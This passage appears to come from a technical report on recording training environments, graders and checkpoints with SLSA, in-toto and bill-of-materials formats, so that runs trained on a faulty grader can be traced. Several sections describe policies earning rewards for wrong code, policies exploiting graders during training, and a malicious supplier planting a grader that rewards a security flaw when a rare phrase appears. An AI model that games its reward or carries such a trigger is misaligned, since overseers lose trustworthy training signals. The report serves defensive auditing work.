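Unlike the other two entries, the property connects the model, the digest and the word "grader" in one line. But its name, like SCAI's attribute text, has no standard wording, so a search can miss other suppliers' graders. A validator checks only that the name and value are text, so it would accept a digest with a missing character.

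| Question | Application component | Part of a dataset | Free-text property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models' records list the faulty file? | Answerable by digest | Only if the file has its own entry inside the dataset | Answerable if all suppliers use the same name |
| Did the model train with it? | Only with a formulation | Only if a description separates training from evaluation | Only if the supplier defined the property that way |
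| What does the grader depend on? | Answerable | Usually not | No |
| Is this file a grader? | No | No | Yes |

A laboratory can combine the encodings by listing grade.py as an application, giving that component a property such as `repair-env:role` with the value "grader", and adding the component to the inputs of each run segment in the formulation. An investigator who knows the property's name can then answer all four questions.

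### Which parts of an environment have a field

The table below covers the rest of repair-env in the same way. "Dedicated" means that the format has a field or class for that kind of item. "Substitute" means that a developer can record the item in a field meant for something else or something more general.

| Part of the environment | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0 | G7 minimum elements |
|---|---|---|---|
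| Package code and libraries | Dedicated: components | Dedicated: software packages | Substitute: model dependencies |
| Container images | Dedicated: `container` components | Dedicated: packages with the purpose `container` | Substitute: model dependencies |
| Task data | Dedicated: datasets | Dedicated: Dataset profile | Dedicated: datasets cluster |
| Grader code | Substitute: application and property | Substitute: package and `usesTool` | Substitute, at a stretch: labelling tool |
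| Reward range | Substitute: property | Substitute: free text on training | Nothing |
| Hosted judge | Substitute: service | Substitute: AI package without a hash | Nothing, if only training uses it |
| Judge prompt | Substitute: file | Substitute: file | Nothing |
| Link from a checkpoint to the environment | Substitute: workflow inputs | Substitute: `trainedOn` or build inputs | Substitute: model dependencies |
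| Change of environment during a run | Substitute: one workflow per segment | Substitute: one build per segment | Nothing |

CycloneDX and SPDX have dedicated fields for the parts of repair-env that also exist outside reinforcement learning, such as packages, images and datasets. Both formats have substitutes for the other parts, so a determined laboratory could describe all of repair-env in either one today. But two laboratories that did so separately would probably produce records that no single search could cover.

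### How complete published records are

A dedicated field is useful only if people fill it in. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) collected data on 2,942,466 public models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. For each one, they ran a generator from the OWASP GenAI Security Project, which reads the model's public page and files, writes a CycloneDX document and scores its completeness.

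The generator counts the filled fields in five categories. If category i has Fᵢ fields, of which fᵢ are present, and a weight of Wᵢ points, then

score = P × (W₁f₁/F₁ + … + W₅f₅/F₅).

P is a penalty for missing critical fields. For example, it is 0.9 if two or three are missing. The weights add up to 100.

| Category | Weight | Average share of points |
|---|---|---|
| Required CycloneDX fields | 20 | 100% |
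| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% |
| Basic information about the model | 20 | 81.75% |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% |

The average score was 54.31, and 269 models shared the top score of 68.7. The documents had the correct structure but little information about how the models were made. Only 39.35% listed a dataset, and 25.40% listed a hyperparameter. If a published model had been trained on repair-env's tasks, an investigator searching by dataset would probably not find it. None of the scored fields covers an environment, so a developer also gets no credit for recording one.

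Information about training was missing from all 97,940 documents, but so was intended use, which is a standard part of a model card. This suggests that the generator doesn't extract these fields even when a developer has supplied the information. `informationAboutTraining` is also an SPDX field with no exact equivalent in CycloneDX's model card. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's limits may affect which fields appear. The figure for datasets is better evidence of developers' habits, since the generator does find datasets in many cases. The documents listed a dataset for 64.93% of models that cited a paper and 35.35% of the others.

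A completed field can contain no useful information. Nearly every document had a description of the model, but only 211 of these contained more than placeholder text. Numbers can also be wrong. One example in CycloneDX's guide lists a model's test score as 58.2, with a confidence interval of 94.28 to 95.72. A program that only checks whether fields are present and correctly formatted would accept this.

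These results concern documents that a tool later assembled from public pages. A laboratory that writes ML-BOMs for its own training runs has much better information, so its records could be far more complete.

### Fields that outsiders can check

*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory tried to use a bill of materials to assess models that other people had trained. The team began with a detailed form in ten categories, from training data to ethical considerations, and filled it in for Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many questions required information that Meta hadn't released or that nobody could verify, and completing the form by hand was too much work to do at scale.

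The team therefore developed AI Risk Scanning (AIRS), a set of 41 fields that a program can fill in from the model's files. The fields include file hashes and the results of scans for unsafe file formats and tests for hidden triggers. In one demonstration, the system blocked a model file from loading after testers had changed a single byte in it.

Nathanson and colleagues compared 26 of the fields with SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6. Their table lists 9 matches for SPDX and 7 for CycloneDX, and only the model's name, identifier, version and licence match in both. They describe SPDX as a strong match for identity and evaluation data and the overlap with CycloneDX as minimal, although the counts differ by only two. The table may also miss some matches. CycloneDX can record a base model in `pedigree` and test results in the model card, and both fields predate version 1.6. SPDX can attach a hash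 to any file, but the table shows no match for a list of file hashes.

None of the 41 AIRS fields covers a training environment, grader or reward, because AIRS includes only what a program can test on a finished model. An auditor without records might instead test a model for signs that it was trained in a particular environment, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In a small trial with 30 items, Nathanson and colleagues tested a method for detecting text that a model had seen in training. It scored 0.646, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Detecting repair-env's grader would probably be harder, because the policy receives only the rewards from grade.py and does not need to see the file's text.

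Outsiders therefore depend on the trainer to record the environment. The team's experience with Llama suggests that a field for the environment should accept "Undisclosed by publisher". An investigator would then at least know not to clear the model, whereas a missing field could mean that no environment exists or that nobody thought to list one.

### Generating a record from training logs

Pepe and colleagues built AIGen to produce SPDX records from information that developers already keep. It runs on top of MLflow, a tool that logs the settings and results of training runs, and can also collect data from GitHub, Kaggle and Hugging Face. For each SPDX field, the user lists possible sources in order of priority, and AIGen tries the next source if one fails. A language model reads the code and documentation to write fields such as the limitations of the model being documented.

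The preliminary evaluation covered only eight open-source projects, in areas such as computer vision, tabular data and recommendation. Pepe and colleagues, who developed AIGen, rated 59% of the 124 fields it produced as perfect and 32% as good, with only minor omissions. Fields copied from a source such as MLflow were consistently perfect. The language model worked well when the relevant information was explicit, but it sometimes invented facts or lost context in long files.

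For repair-env, the training system could write the manifest's root hash and the digest of grade.py into MLflow as run parameters. AIGen could then copy them into SPDX's `hyperparameter` field. A digest isn't really a hyperparameter, but the value would be exact and searchable. Letting the language model infer the environment's version from a README file would be risky, because a plausible but wrong version could lead an investigator to clear an affected run. AIBoMGen avoids this risk by recording and signing the inputs during training, though it doesn't support environments like repair-env.

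AIGen also accepts plugins, so a developer could add a collector for training environments without changing the main program. Deciding where the collector should put the grader in SPDX is harder, and building that choice into one generator wouldn't make it a standard.

### The case for a small, extensible standard

The organisations behind these formats have a reasonable reply to complaints about missing fields. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group describes its elements as a minimum set that is neither mandatory nor exhaustive, and says that some sectors may need additional elements or whole clusters. Representatives of several governments had to agree on every item. They considered a separate element for a system's level of autonomy, for instance, but decided against it, partly because jurisdictions may handle autonomy differently. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, says in its announcement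 *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) that the G7 document is likely to change as AI develops.

CycloneDX's model card draws heavily on Google's TensorFlow Model Card Toolkit because few other frameworks existed when the card was designed. The toolkit has since been archived, and the CycloneDX project plans significant improvements to the model card in future versions.

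Developers can also add the fields they need themselves. In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) extended CycloneDX 1.5 for research on sensitive data such as health records, with additions including the source of the training data, a hash of the container in which a job ran and a hash of the job's results. They checked that the extended documents still worked with CycloneDX validators and tried the system in a simulated research facility. A laboratory could add a grader's digest and reward range in the same way.

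As with custom in-toto predicates, this works well inside one laboratory but less well when environments and models pass between organisations. CycloneDX lets organisations register a prefix for their property names, such as `acme:`. This prevents naming clashes, but two companies can still use different names for the same property. A buyer who asks suppliers for the G7 minimum elements will receive a document that contains all of them but doesn't mention a grader, and may not realise that anything is missing.

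New versions of both formats, SPDX 3.1 and CycloneDX 2.0, are forthcoming. CycloneDX has announced that version 2.0 can record what an AI agent may do, which tools it may call and what it has actually done. These features concern finished systems, and the announcement mentions no field for a training environment, grader or reward.

Another planned feature could make environment records more reliable. In version 2.0, each finding can include the method and tool used to produce it, the confidence level, the time, and who made the claim. If this extends to the inputs of a training run, a record could show whether every machine computed the grader digest itself or somebody copied it from a configuration file.

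## Why a true record does not show that a grader is right

Suppose the maintainer of repair-env publishes a complete manifest, signed build provenance, evidence of two-party review and an ML-BOM, and every entry is accurate. An investigator could then identify the grader exactly and still not know whether it rewards the right patches.

Integrity, authenticity and validity are easy to confuse. A grader has integrity if it is the version people reviewed, with no unauthorised changes since. A record is authentic if the named party made it. A grader is valid if it rewards the attempts it should and no others. Digests and signatures are good evidence of integrity and authenticity. Validity depends on what counts as a correct solution, so somebody has to compare the grader's rewards with their own judgement of which attempts are correct.

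### A faulty test with faultless records

Version 1.4.1 of repair-env fixes the bug that counted crashed test runs as passes. One task still asks the policy to repair the date-parsing library, which should accept 29 February only in leap years. One of the policy's patches treats every year divisible by four as a leap year, so it accepts 29 February 1900, although 1900 was not a leap year. The patch passes the hidden test, which tries only 2024 and 2023. The judge model approves the patch as an honest attempt to fix the bug, and it earns a reward of 1.

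| Record | What it correctly establishes | What nobody checked |
|---|---|---|
| Signed manifest | The training system loaded the released test | Whether the test covers years like 1900 |
| SLSA build provenance | The package came from the reviewed commit | Whether the code in that commit is right |
| Evidence of review | Two people approved the test | Whether either of them thought of 1900 |
| SBOM | The image contains the listed version of pytest | Whether the tests that pytest runs are adequate |
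| Signed test result | The reference fix earned 1, and the unchanged files and a crashing patch earned 0 | Whether other wrong patches earn 0 |

None of these records contains an error, so an investigator wouldn't find the problem by checking them more carefully.

### Code quality and malicious producers

SLSA defines integrity as protection against "tampering or unauthorized modification". It explicitly excludes code quality, and doesn't show whether developers "followed secure coding practices". The leap-year test is even further outside its scope, since a developer could follow all of those practices and still forget that 1900 was not a leap year.

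SLSA also "does not address organizations that intentionally produce malicious software". A malicious producer can meet its definition of source integrity, which requires only that the source represents the producer's intent and that everyone followed the expected process. If the author of repair-env wants policies to learn to leave a security flaw in place, a grader that rewards doing so represents that intent. The grader could reach Build Level 3, and also Source Level 4 if a second reviewer cooperates.

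According to the working draft of SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, such an attack "cannot be directly mitigated through SLSA controls". The draft tells users to find some other basis for trust, such as an active community that reads the code, or a producer with a reputation to lose. For open-source software, SLSA can help a little by forcing the malicious code into a public repository, where someone may notice it. But repair-env keeps its hidden tests in a private store, so outsiders couldn't read the files that largely determine the reward even if grade.py were published.

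Records are more useful against a malicious contributor inside an honest organisation, because reviewers may catch the change. If an investigator later finds one poisoned test, they can also use authenticated source records to find everything else the same person changed.

### Audits of exactly identified tasks

In 2026, OpenAI found many faulty tasks in two widely used coding benchmarks. Developers use benchmarks to test models rather than train them, but these two have much the same parts as repair-env, with a repository, a prompt and hidden tests for each task. Every task comes from a past change to a code repository, so it is easy to identify exactly.

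OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024. Three experts had independently reviewed each of the 1,699 candidates from which the 500 were chosen. The audit covered the problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

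In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the prompt didn't specify. For example, the tests for one problem import a function called `get_annotation`, which the prompt never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the prompt left out. In training, tests like these would give some correct patches a reward of 0. They could also reward memorization, because a policy that had seen the original fix could reproduce the function's name. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the problem for some tasks.

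OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in place of the old one, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing SWE-bench Pro too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken, and two separate reviews then examined those tasks. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher, who made the final judgement, found 200 broken (27.4% of the public set). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

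These percentages don't come from random samples. The SWE-bench Verified audit covered only 138 of the 500 problems, and 59.4% of 138 is about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole set. Choosing problems that a model often fails is also a poor way to find overly lenient tests, because a model passes lenient tests. The SWE-bench Pro audit did look for them. The agents flagged 4.1% of tasks as having lenient tests and the engineers flagged 9.4%, so the estimate depends heavily on who checks.

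Other audits have the same gap. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) describes an audit of 150 failed attempts from five computer-use benchmarks, which found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong but didn't examine any passes.

### Faults in environments built for training

Environments generated by a language model can have far more faults. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a model create 500 imitation websites, including shops and banks, with 6,842 tasks. They call a task feasible if a search program can find a sequence of actions, up to a maximum length, that satisfies the task's completion check. At first, only 48.6% of the tasks were feasible.

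One infeasible task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The "Add to cart" button changed the page but added nothing to the cart. The completion check required an order with the status "placed", and no button on the site could set that status. A policy would have earned no reward for this task however well it behaved.

Zhang and colleagues used fixed rules and language-model checkers to find such faults, then repaired them in rounds. After three rounds, 90.7% of the tasks were feasible, and the final figure was 94.8%. The repair process had used the same feasibility check, which could have inflated the result. They therefore also checked a sample of tasks with a separately written search program, which gave 92.9%, and replayed some by hand, which gave 91.7%. The repairs also seem to matter for training. Without the feasibility checker, the share of feasible tasks fell to 75.6%, and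 the trained policy's success rate fell from 58.7% to 38.5%.

For a task to be valid, some attempt must be able to succeed and wrong attempts must fail. Feasibility covers only the first requirement. If the completion check for the mouse task tested only the order's status, a policy could buy a keyboard and earn the full reward.

Developers of coding environments report smaller but similar problems. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes a fixed record of actual test runs that marks 6.9% of the tasks in one collection as invalid, mostly because they failed in their own starting state. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that in 2.5% of cases the grader itself applied the reference fix, so the reward did not depend on what the policy had written. A manifest would still identify such a grader correctly and carry a genuine signature.

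### How much harm a wrong reward does

Some errors in a grader may do little harm. Suppose it rewards a correct patch with probability t and a wrong patch with probability f. Correct patches then receive t − f more reward on average, so training should still favour them as long as t is greater than f. This holds if the errors are random. The leap-year patch, however, passes every time, so its f is 1 and more attempts will not average the error out.

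Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested the effect of such persistent errors by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python problems. Some runs used the original tests, about three per problem, and others used a stricter set of about 105 per problem. Under the original tests, the policy earned 2,821 rewards for programs that the stricter tests rejected. Zhang judged 47.57% of these to be genuinely wrong code. Still, after 400 updates, the two groups of runs differed by only 0.20 percentage points on new problems, too little to distinguish from zero.

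That result is mildly reassuring, but Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer runs. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes* cites another experiment in which making half the training graders too lenient lowered the policy's true ability by 7 points. Lenient tests also seem common. Zhang cites an audit of two public sets of coding tasks in which 25% to 28.5% of the tasks examined accepted at least one wrong solution. A laboratory would be unwise to assume that its faulty graders are harmless.

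### Attaching a validity check to a digest

Provenance can't establish validity, but it makes validity checks much more useful. SLSA makes a similar argument about ordinary software. Someone can change a program's code even after careful scanning and review, and provenance gives users a reason to believe the review still applies to the package they received.

The same is true of a signed test result whose subject is the root hash of repair-env's manifest. When the maintainer adds the year 1900 to the leap-year test and releases version 1.4.2, the root hash changes, so the old result doesn't cover the new release and nobody has to remember to withdraw it. A laboratory can also search its records for every environment release that has no validity check and decide which to examine first.

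A changed digest is only a rough guide to what needs checking again. The result for version 1.4.1 covers 6,000 tests, three for each task, and different changes affect different parts of it:

| Change | Does the root hash change? | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of one hidden test | Yes | The 3 for that task |
| A new version of grade.py | Yes | All 6,000 |
| A spelling correction in the README | Yes | None, if no program reads the file |
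| A different model behind the hosted judge's name | No | The 2,000 with reference fixes, since only these reach the judge |
| A more capable policy | No | The search for wrong patches that earn a reward |

Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes that each piece of evidence should list what it depends on, such as source code, tools, models and hardware. After a change, people can reuse a result only if they know all its dependencies and none has changed. If the list may be incomplete, they have to repeat more of the checks. Under this rule, results that depend on the hosted judge would be reusable only for a short time.

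Koch's September 2026 paper is about deciding when to release software and hardware that AI agents helped make, but its rules also suit training environments. It treats SLSA provenance, in-toto attestations and ML-BOMs as evidence for particular properties and never as general proof of safety. Each source of evidence has a fixed list of properties that it may establish. For a piece of evidence e,

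trusted(e) = claimed(e) ∩ allowed(source of e).

A build platform may establish which commit a package came from. If its record also claimed that the grader was valid, Koch's rules would reject the record, because validity isn't on the list of properties the platform is trusted to establish. An overall claim passes only if the trusted properties of its supporting evidence cover everything the claim requires and no result has failed.

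Suppose a laboratory requires four things before it trains with repair-env: the package came from the right commit, two people reviewed it, the grader accepts correct patches, and the grader rejects wrong ones. SLSA records can establish the commit and the review. An SBOM establishes none of the four, so the laboratory needs separate evidence for the two requirements about the grader. Koch's system is still a design with a reference implementation, and Koch doesn't claim that it works better in production.

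### What makes a check worth signing

A signature on the words "grader validated" would be nearly worthless. The signed statement needs enough detail for someone else to decide how far to trust it. For repair-env, it should include:

- the manifest's root hash, the judge's name and settings, and the date
- the method for choosing tasks, and how many the checker examined
- the correct and wrong solutions that the checker tried, with their digests
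- every result, including failures and tasks that the checker couldn't run
- who did the checking, and whether they could change the environment
- the conditions under which someone should repeat the check.

The correct solutions should include some that differ from the reference fix. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) points out that running the reference through a grader shows only that the two agree on the cases tested. The project's developers found 28 defects in their own graders and related files, 24 of which kept models from getting credit they should have received. In all but one case, they had at first blamed the model. For repair-env, a second engineer could fix each bug without seeing the reference. If a hidden test rejected the new fix, somebody would have to decide whether the fix or the test was wrong.

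Wrong solutions are harder to choose because a solution can be wrong in so many ways. In the same project, a fluid-dynamics task gave full marks to a 134-line program that didn't simulate anything. It evaluated formulas from the task's specification and set one of the required measurements to zero.

A model can supply more candidates. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per problem before training and marked those that passed the original tests but failed stricter ones. Problems with many such solutions tended to be the ones where the policy later earned undeserved rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Sampling 16 solutions for each of repair-env's 2,000 tasks would take 32,000 attempts, about as many as eight updates of a run the size of INTELLECT-3. Most of the effort would go into writing the stricter tests.

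The number of attempts matters when a check finds nothing. If a grader rejects all n wrong patches in a random sample, then with 95% confidence its acceptance rate for patches of that kind is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With 16 patches, the limit is about 17%, and with 100 it is about 3%. The calculation applies only to patches like those in the sample, so a policy that writes different patches may still find a flaw.

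The checker's independence matters most if the author may be malicious. Koch describes five degrees of independence, from an agent that checks its own work to a check by a separate organisation. Using a second AI model does not by itself reach the higher degrees. For an environment from an outside supplier, the checker should be unable to edit the grader or the criteria, and should keep the wrong solutions used to test the grader private until the supplier has committed to the release's digest. Otherwise, the supplier could write a grader that rejects those solutions but rewards similar ones. Even a good check could miss a grader that rewards a security flaw only when a rare phrase appears in the patch.

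Improvement in the policy should be one reason to repeat a check. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* that checks before training miss flaws that appear only as the policy improves. Their system looks for exploited graders during training and patches them. Each patch must pass three automated checks, which confirm that it blocks the exploit and that the grader still accepts valid solutions. The attempt that exposed the flaw keeps its reward, so that the policy has no incentive to hide what it did.

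Each patch changes the grader's digest, so the laboratory would need to start a new run segment and attach a new validity check. It should also keep the old grader's failed check, since the earlier checkpoints were trained on that grader's rewards.

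## Joining the records to find affected training runs

When a check finds a faulty grader, the investigator has the digest of one file and needs a list of affected checkpoints. They have to find the environment releases that contain the file, the runs that loaded those releases, and everything later trained from those runs.

### Existing manifests for training environments

No published format appears to join SLSA, in-toto and SBOM records for a training environment. Searches on 4 December 2026 for an "environment manifest", an "environment card", and a bill of materials, SBOM or attestation for reinforcement learning environments found none. The searches were short and may have missed proposals still under discussion. Koch's review of tools and standards for AI-assisted engineering, which closed on 23 September 2026, also treats provenance, attestations and bills of materials as separate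 components. Koch mentions the tool kBs-aibom, which generates CycloneDX ML-BOMs for training jobs and evaluation software and marks each attribute as declared, inferred or unresolved.

Several projects have their own manifests, and the most detailed is in NVIDIA's NeMo Gym. According to *nemo_gym.environment.manifest*, it has fields for the reward range and for whether each dataset is for training or validation. But it identifies the environment by a version label and each dataset by a file path, so someone could replace a dataset without changing the manifest.

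Other projects also rely on labels. The example OpenEnv manifest in Hugging Face's *Concepts* names the image by a mutable tag, `my-env:latest`. The Environments Hub takes its version numbers from a label in the package's settings, according to Prime Intellect's *Create & Upload Environment*. An example on the same page lists a Git repository as a dependency without naming a commit, so two installations of the same version could contain different code.

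Harbor's format is closer to what an investigator needs. A Harbor dataset manifest lists each task with the SHA-256 digest of its archive. Users can still avoid the digests, because a loader that Meridian Labs documents follows the "latest" tag by default.

These manifests describe environments, not the runs that used them. The nearest published practice for runs is in *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a paper about a 35-billion-parameter model. Its developers seal each release of training data with a manifest of inputs, versions and hashes, and write a completion marker last so that unfinished releases are easy to recognise. Their reinforcement learning records also tie each reward to a policy version. This is one project's procedure, not a shared format.

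### Linking repair-env's records

A laboratory can join the records itself, because most of them already identify their subjects by digest. Spoczynski and colleagues suggest in-toto for checking a model's whole life cycle. The missing piece is a record of each training run. Here is an invented one for a single run segment (a stretch of training with fixed inputs):

```
{
  "run": "A",
  "segment": 2,
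  "updates": [1801, 2600],
  "startsFrom": {"update": 1800, "sha256": "18f3…"},
  "environments": [
    {"name": "repair-env",
     "manifest": {"sha256": "f0b6…"}}
  ],
  "checkpoints": [
    {"update": 1900, "sha256": "52c7…"},
    "(6 more)",
    {"update": 2600, "sha256": "b1d8…"}
  ]
}
```

The same facts would fit into SLSA provenance for the segment, with the checkpoints as subjects and the environments among the dependencies. The record has to list every checkpoint, because if it listed only the last one, an investigator who found a copy of the checkpoint from update 1,900 couldn't connect it to the segment.

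The run record then joins the others as follows:

| Record | Linked record | Key that joins them |
|---|---|---|
| Run record | Release manifest | The manifest's root hash |
| Release manifest | grade.py, hidden tests and dataset file | The digest of each file |
| Release manifest | SLSA provenance for each image | The image digest, from images.json |
| Release manifest | SBOM for each image | The image digest |
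| Release manifest | Signed test result | The manifest's root hash |
| Release manifest | in-toto records of writing and review | The digest of each file |
| Run record | Record of the run it started from | The starting checkpoint's digest |
| Record of a distilled model | Record of the model it imitates | The digest of the training answers, then the checkpoint that wrote them |

A join fails if two records use different digests for the same thing, which can easily happen with container images. An image for several types of processor has one digest for the index that lists all the variants and another for each variant. If the provenance covers only the index and the training machine reports the variant it loaded, the digests won't match. NVIDIA avoids this problem by attaching SLSA provenance to both kinds of digest for its AICR images, according to its verification guide, *supply chain verification*.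 The maintainer of repair-env could do the same, or list both digests in images.json.

### Tracing the faulty grader

Suppose a laboratory has three training runs and saves a checkpoint every 100 updates. The faulty grade.py, which sometimes counts a crashed test run as a pass, has the digest d94e… and first appeared in repair-env 1.4.0.

| Model or run | Starts from | Grader it used | Checkpoints |
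|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, 4,000 updates | The pretrained model | Version 1.3.0 up to update 1,800, faulty 1.4.0 up to update 2,600, then 1.4.1 | 40 |
| Run B, 3,000 updates | Run A's checkpoint at update 2,200 | Version 1.4.1 | 30 |
| Run C, 2,000 updates | The pretrained model | Version 1.4.0 with grade.py corrected by hand | 20 |
| Model D | A smaller pretrained model | None; it imitates run A's final checkpoint | 1 |
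| Model E | A smaller pretrained model | None; it imitates run A's checkpoint at update 1,500 | 1 |

Models D and E come from distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one. With complete records, the search has four steps:

1. Search the stored manifests for d94e…. Only the manifest for version 1.4.0 contains it, and its root hash is f0b6….
2. Search the run records for f0b6…. Only run A's second segment lists it.
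3. Take every checkpoint from that segment. There are eight, from update 1,900 to update 2,600. The checkpoint at update 1,800 is clean because the machines loaded the faulty grader just after saving it.
4. Find everything trained from an affected checkpoint, and repeat until nothing new turns up.

The last step is a recursive rule. Let b be the faulty file's digest, I(x) the digests of all the files that the training system used since the checkpoint before x, and P(x) the models that x came from. Then x is affected if

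b is in I(x), or some model in P(x) is affected.

P(x) has to include more than the starting weights. Model D started from a clean pretrained model but was trained on data that an affected checkpoint generated, so a search through starting checkpoints alone would miss Model D. If the laboratory used an affected checkpoint as a judge or to write tasks, that checkpoint belongs in P(x) too.

The rule adds run A's 14 later checkpoints, from update 2,700 to update 4,000, although their segment used the corrected grader. It also adds all 30 of run B's checkpoints and model D. The complete list has 53 models:

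| Source | Affected | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Run A | 22, from update 1,900 to the end | 18 |
| Run B | 30 | 0 |
| Run C | 0 | 20 |
| Distilled models | Model D | Model E |

Run C is clean, but the investigator can confirm this only if the laboratory kept the manifest of the hand-corrected copy, whose root hash matches no published release. Without that manifest, the right entry for run C would be "unknown".

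A grader's rewards may also keep entering training for a short time after someone replaces it. INTELLECT-3's training software updates the policy while the policy is still generating rollouts, and Senghaas and colleagues discard a rollout only if more than a set number of policy versions contributed to it. Rewards from the faulty grader could therefore affect a few updates after update 2,600. This doesn't change the list above, which already includes every later checkpoint. But a new run started from the clean checkpoint at update 1,800 would be affected if it reused queued rollouts that the faulty grader had already scored, so the run record should identify any rollouts carried over from another run.

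### The same search with poorer records

Suppose the run records contain version labels instead of digests. Run A's configuration specified `latest`, and the machines loaded new releases when they restarted after updates 1,800 and 2,600. The label never changed, so the training system didn't start new segments, and the record shows `latest` for all 4,000 updates. Run C's record shows `1.4.0`, because the engineer who corrected `grade.py` didn't change the version number.

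A search for "1.4.0" finds only run C, which is clean, and misses all 53 affected models. An investigator who treated "latest" as a possible match would have to flag all 92 models. The release date of 1.4.0 could rule out run A's earliest checkpoints if someone had recorded when each was saved.

A search by digest can't find anything the records leave out. If run B's record omits its starting checkpoint, the search misses 30 models. It misses even more if the fault is in the small library that grade.py uses to read test results and the manifest covers only repair-env's own files. If run A used a faulty version of this library during the same 800 updates, a search for the library's digest would find nothing.

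| Records | Affected models found, of 53 | Clean models flagged, of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete digests | 53 | 0 |
| Labels, searching for "1.4.0" | 0 | 20 |
| Labels, treating "latest" as a match | 53 | 39 |
| Digests, without run B's starting checkpoint | 23 | 0 |
| Digests, without the imported library | 0 | 0 |

The errors in the last two rows are harder to notice because an incomplete list of digests looks the same as a complete one, whereas "latest" is visibly ambiguous. A run record could follow Koch's rule for incomplete lists of dependencies and state which parts of the environment it covers. A search with no matches would then return "unknown" for anything outside those parts.

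### Missing dependencies in 714 public pipelines

Missing dependencies are common in practice. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) measured them in public projects that use DVC (Data Version Control), a tool for managing machine learning pipelines. A DVC project has a file that lists each pipeline stage, such as preparing data or evaluating a model, with its command, dependencies, parameters and outputs. When someone reruns the pipeline, DVC repeats a stage only if something listed for it has changed. If a stage also reads an unlisted file, DVC can reuse an outdated result.

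In October 2026, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla collected 714 such pipelines with a total of 38,083 commits. They compared each commit with the previous one to work out which stages DVC would have rerun. A separate program traced which local Python files each stage's script imports, directly or through other files, and which configuration files are named in the code. They counted a stale reuse whenever one of these files had changed but DVC would have reused the old result.

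DVC's rule avoided 83.4% of stage executions, but 3.3% of commits had at least one stale reuse. These commits were concentrated in 31% of the pipelines. Gaps in the dependency lists were far more common. In the latest version of each project, 54% of the stages that run a Python script had at least one local code dependency missing from their list. Most of these gaps had no effect at the time, because the missing file rarely changed unless a listed one did too.

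The program could have been wrong about what counts as a dependency, so Mukhopadhyay and Nalla checked 40 randomly chosen cases by hand and confirmed a missing dependency in 36. In 14 cases the change plausibly altered the result, which suggests that about 1.2% of all commits had a stale reuse that mattered. One of the 14 was a rewritten system prompt for language-model agents in a benchmark. Missing a change to the judge's prompt in repair-env would be a similar error.

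They also tried to run 40 flagged stages before and after the change. Only three ran successfully with consistent results, and the output changed in one of them. Many of the others failed because of missing files or packages, so this test reveals little about how often stale reuse matters. It does show that a public pipeline's records are seldom enough to run it again.

Evaluation stages had the highest rate of stale reuse, at 4.9% of reused stages, compared with 2.8% for training and 2.0% for data preparation. This is a bad sign for training environments, because a grader does much the same job as an evaluation stage.

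One of the pipelines estimates home values for the assessor's office in Cook County, Illinois. Until August 2024, its dependency lists left out the scripts that its stages ran. In January 2024, someone corrected a line in the evaluation script that had capped estimated values at 1 instead of keeping them at or above 1. Because the script wasn't listed, DVC would have reused the old evaluation results. The replay found stale reuse in 83 of the 264 commits before the maintainers added the scripts to the lists, and in none of the 141 afterwards.

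A signed record can still leave out a dependency. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla also built a release check that verifies signatures, digests, dates and the signer's authority, and it rejected eight of nine kinds of bad evidence. It accepted the ninth, a result whose dependency list was incomplete, because all the signatures and digests were correct.

Listing dependencies automatically worked much better:

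| Rule for repeating stages | Stages repeated | Commits with stale code or configuration | Including changes to installed software |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project's own lists | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Own lists plus imported files | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| The same, plus lists of installed software | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Repeat everything after an unexplained change | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

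Spot checks were a weak substitute because new files kept introducing more missing dependencies. In a simulation, rerunning 10% of the reused stages and adding each missing dependency it revealed reduced the number of commits with stale reuse by only 22%, even assuming that every outdated input changed the output.

The 3.3% figure is not an estimate of how many training runs an investigator would miss. The study covers no reinforcement learning environments, and many public DVC projects are coursework or personal projects. People also typically write DVC's lists by hand, while a signing tool can list every file in a directory automatically. The figure is a lower bound because the program can't detect files that a script finds while running.

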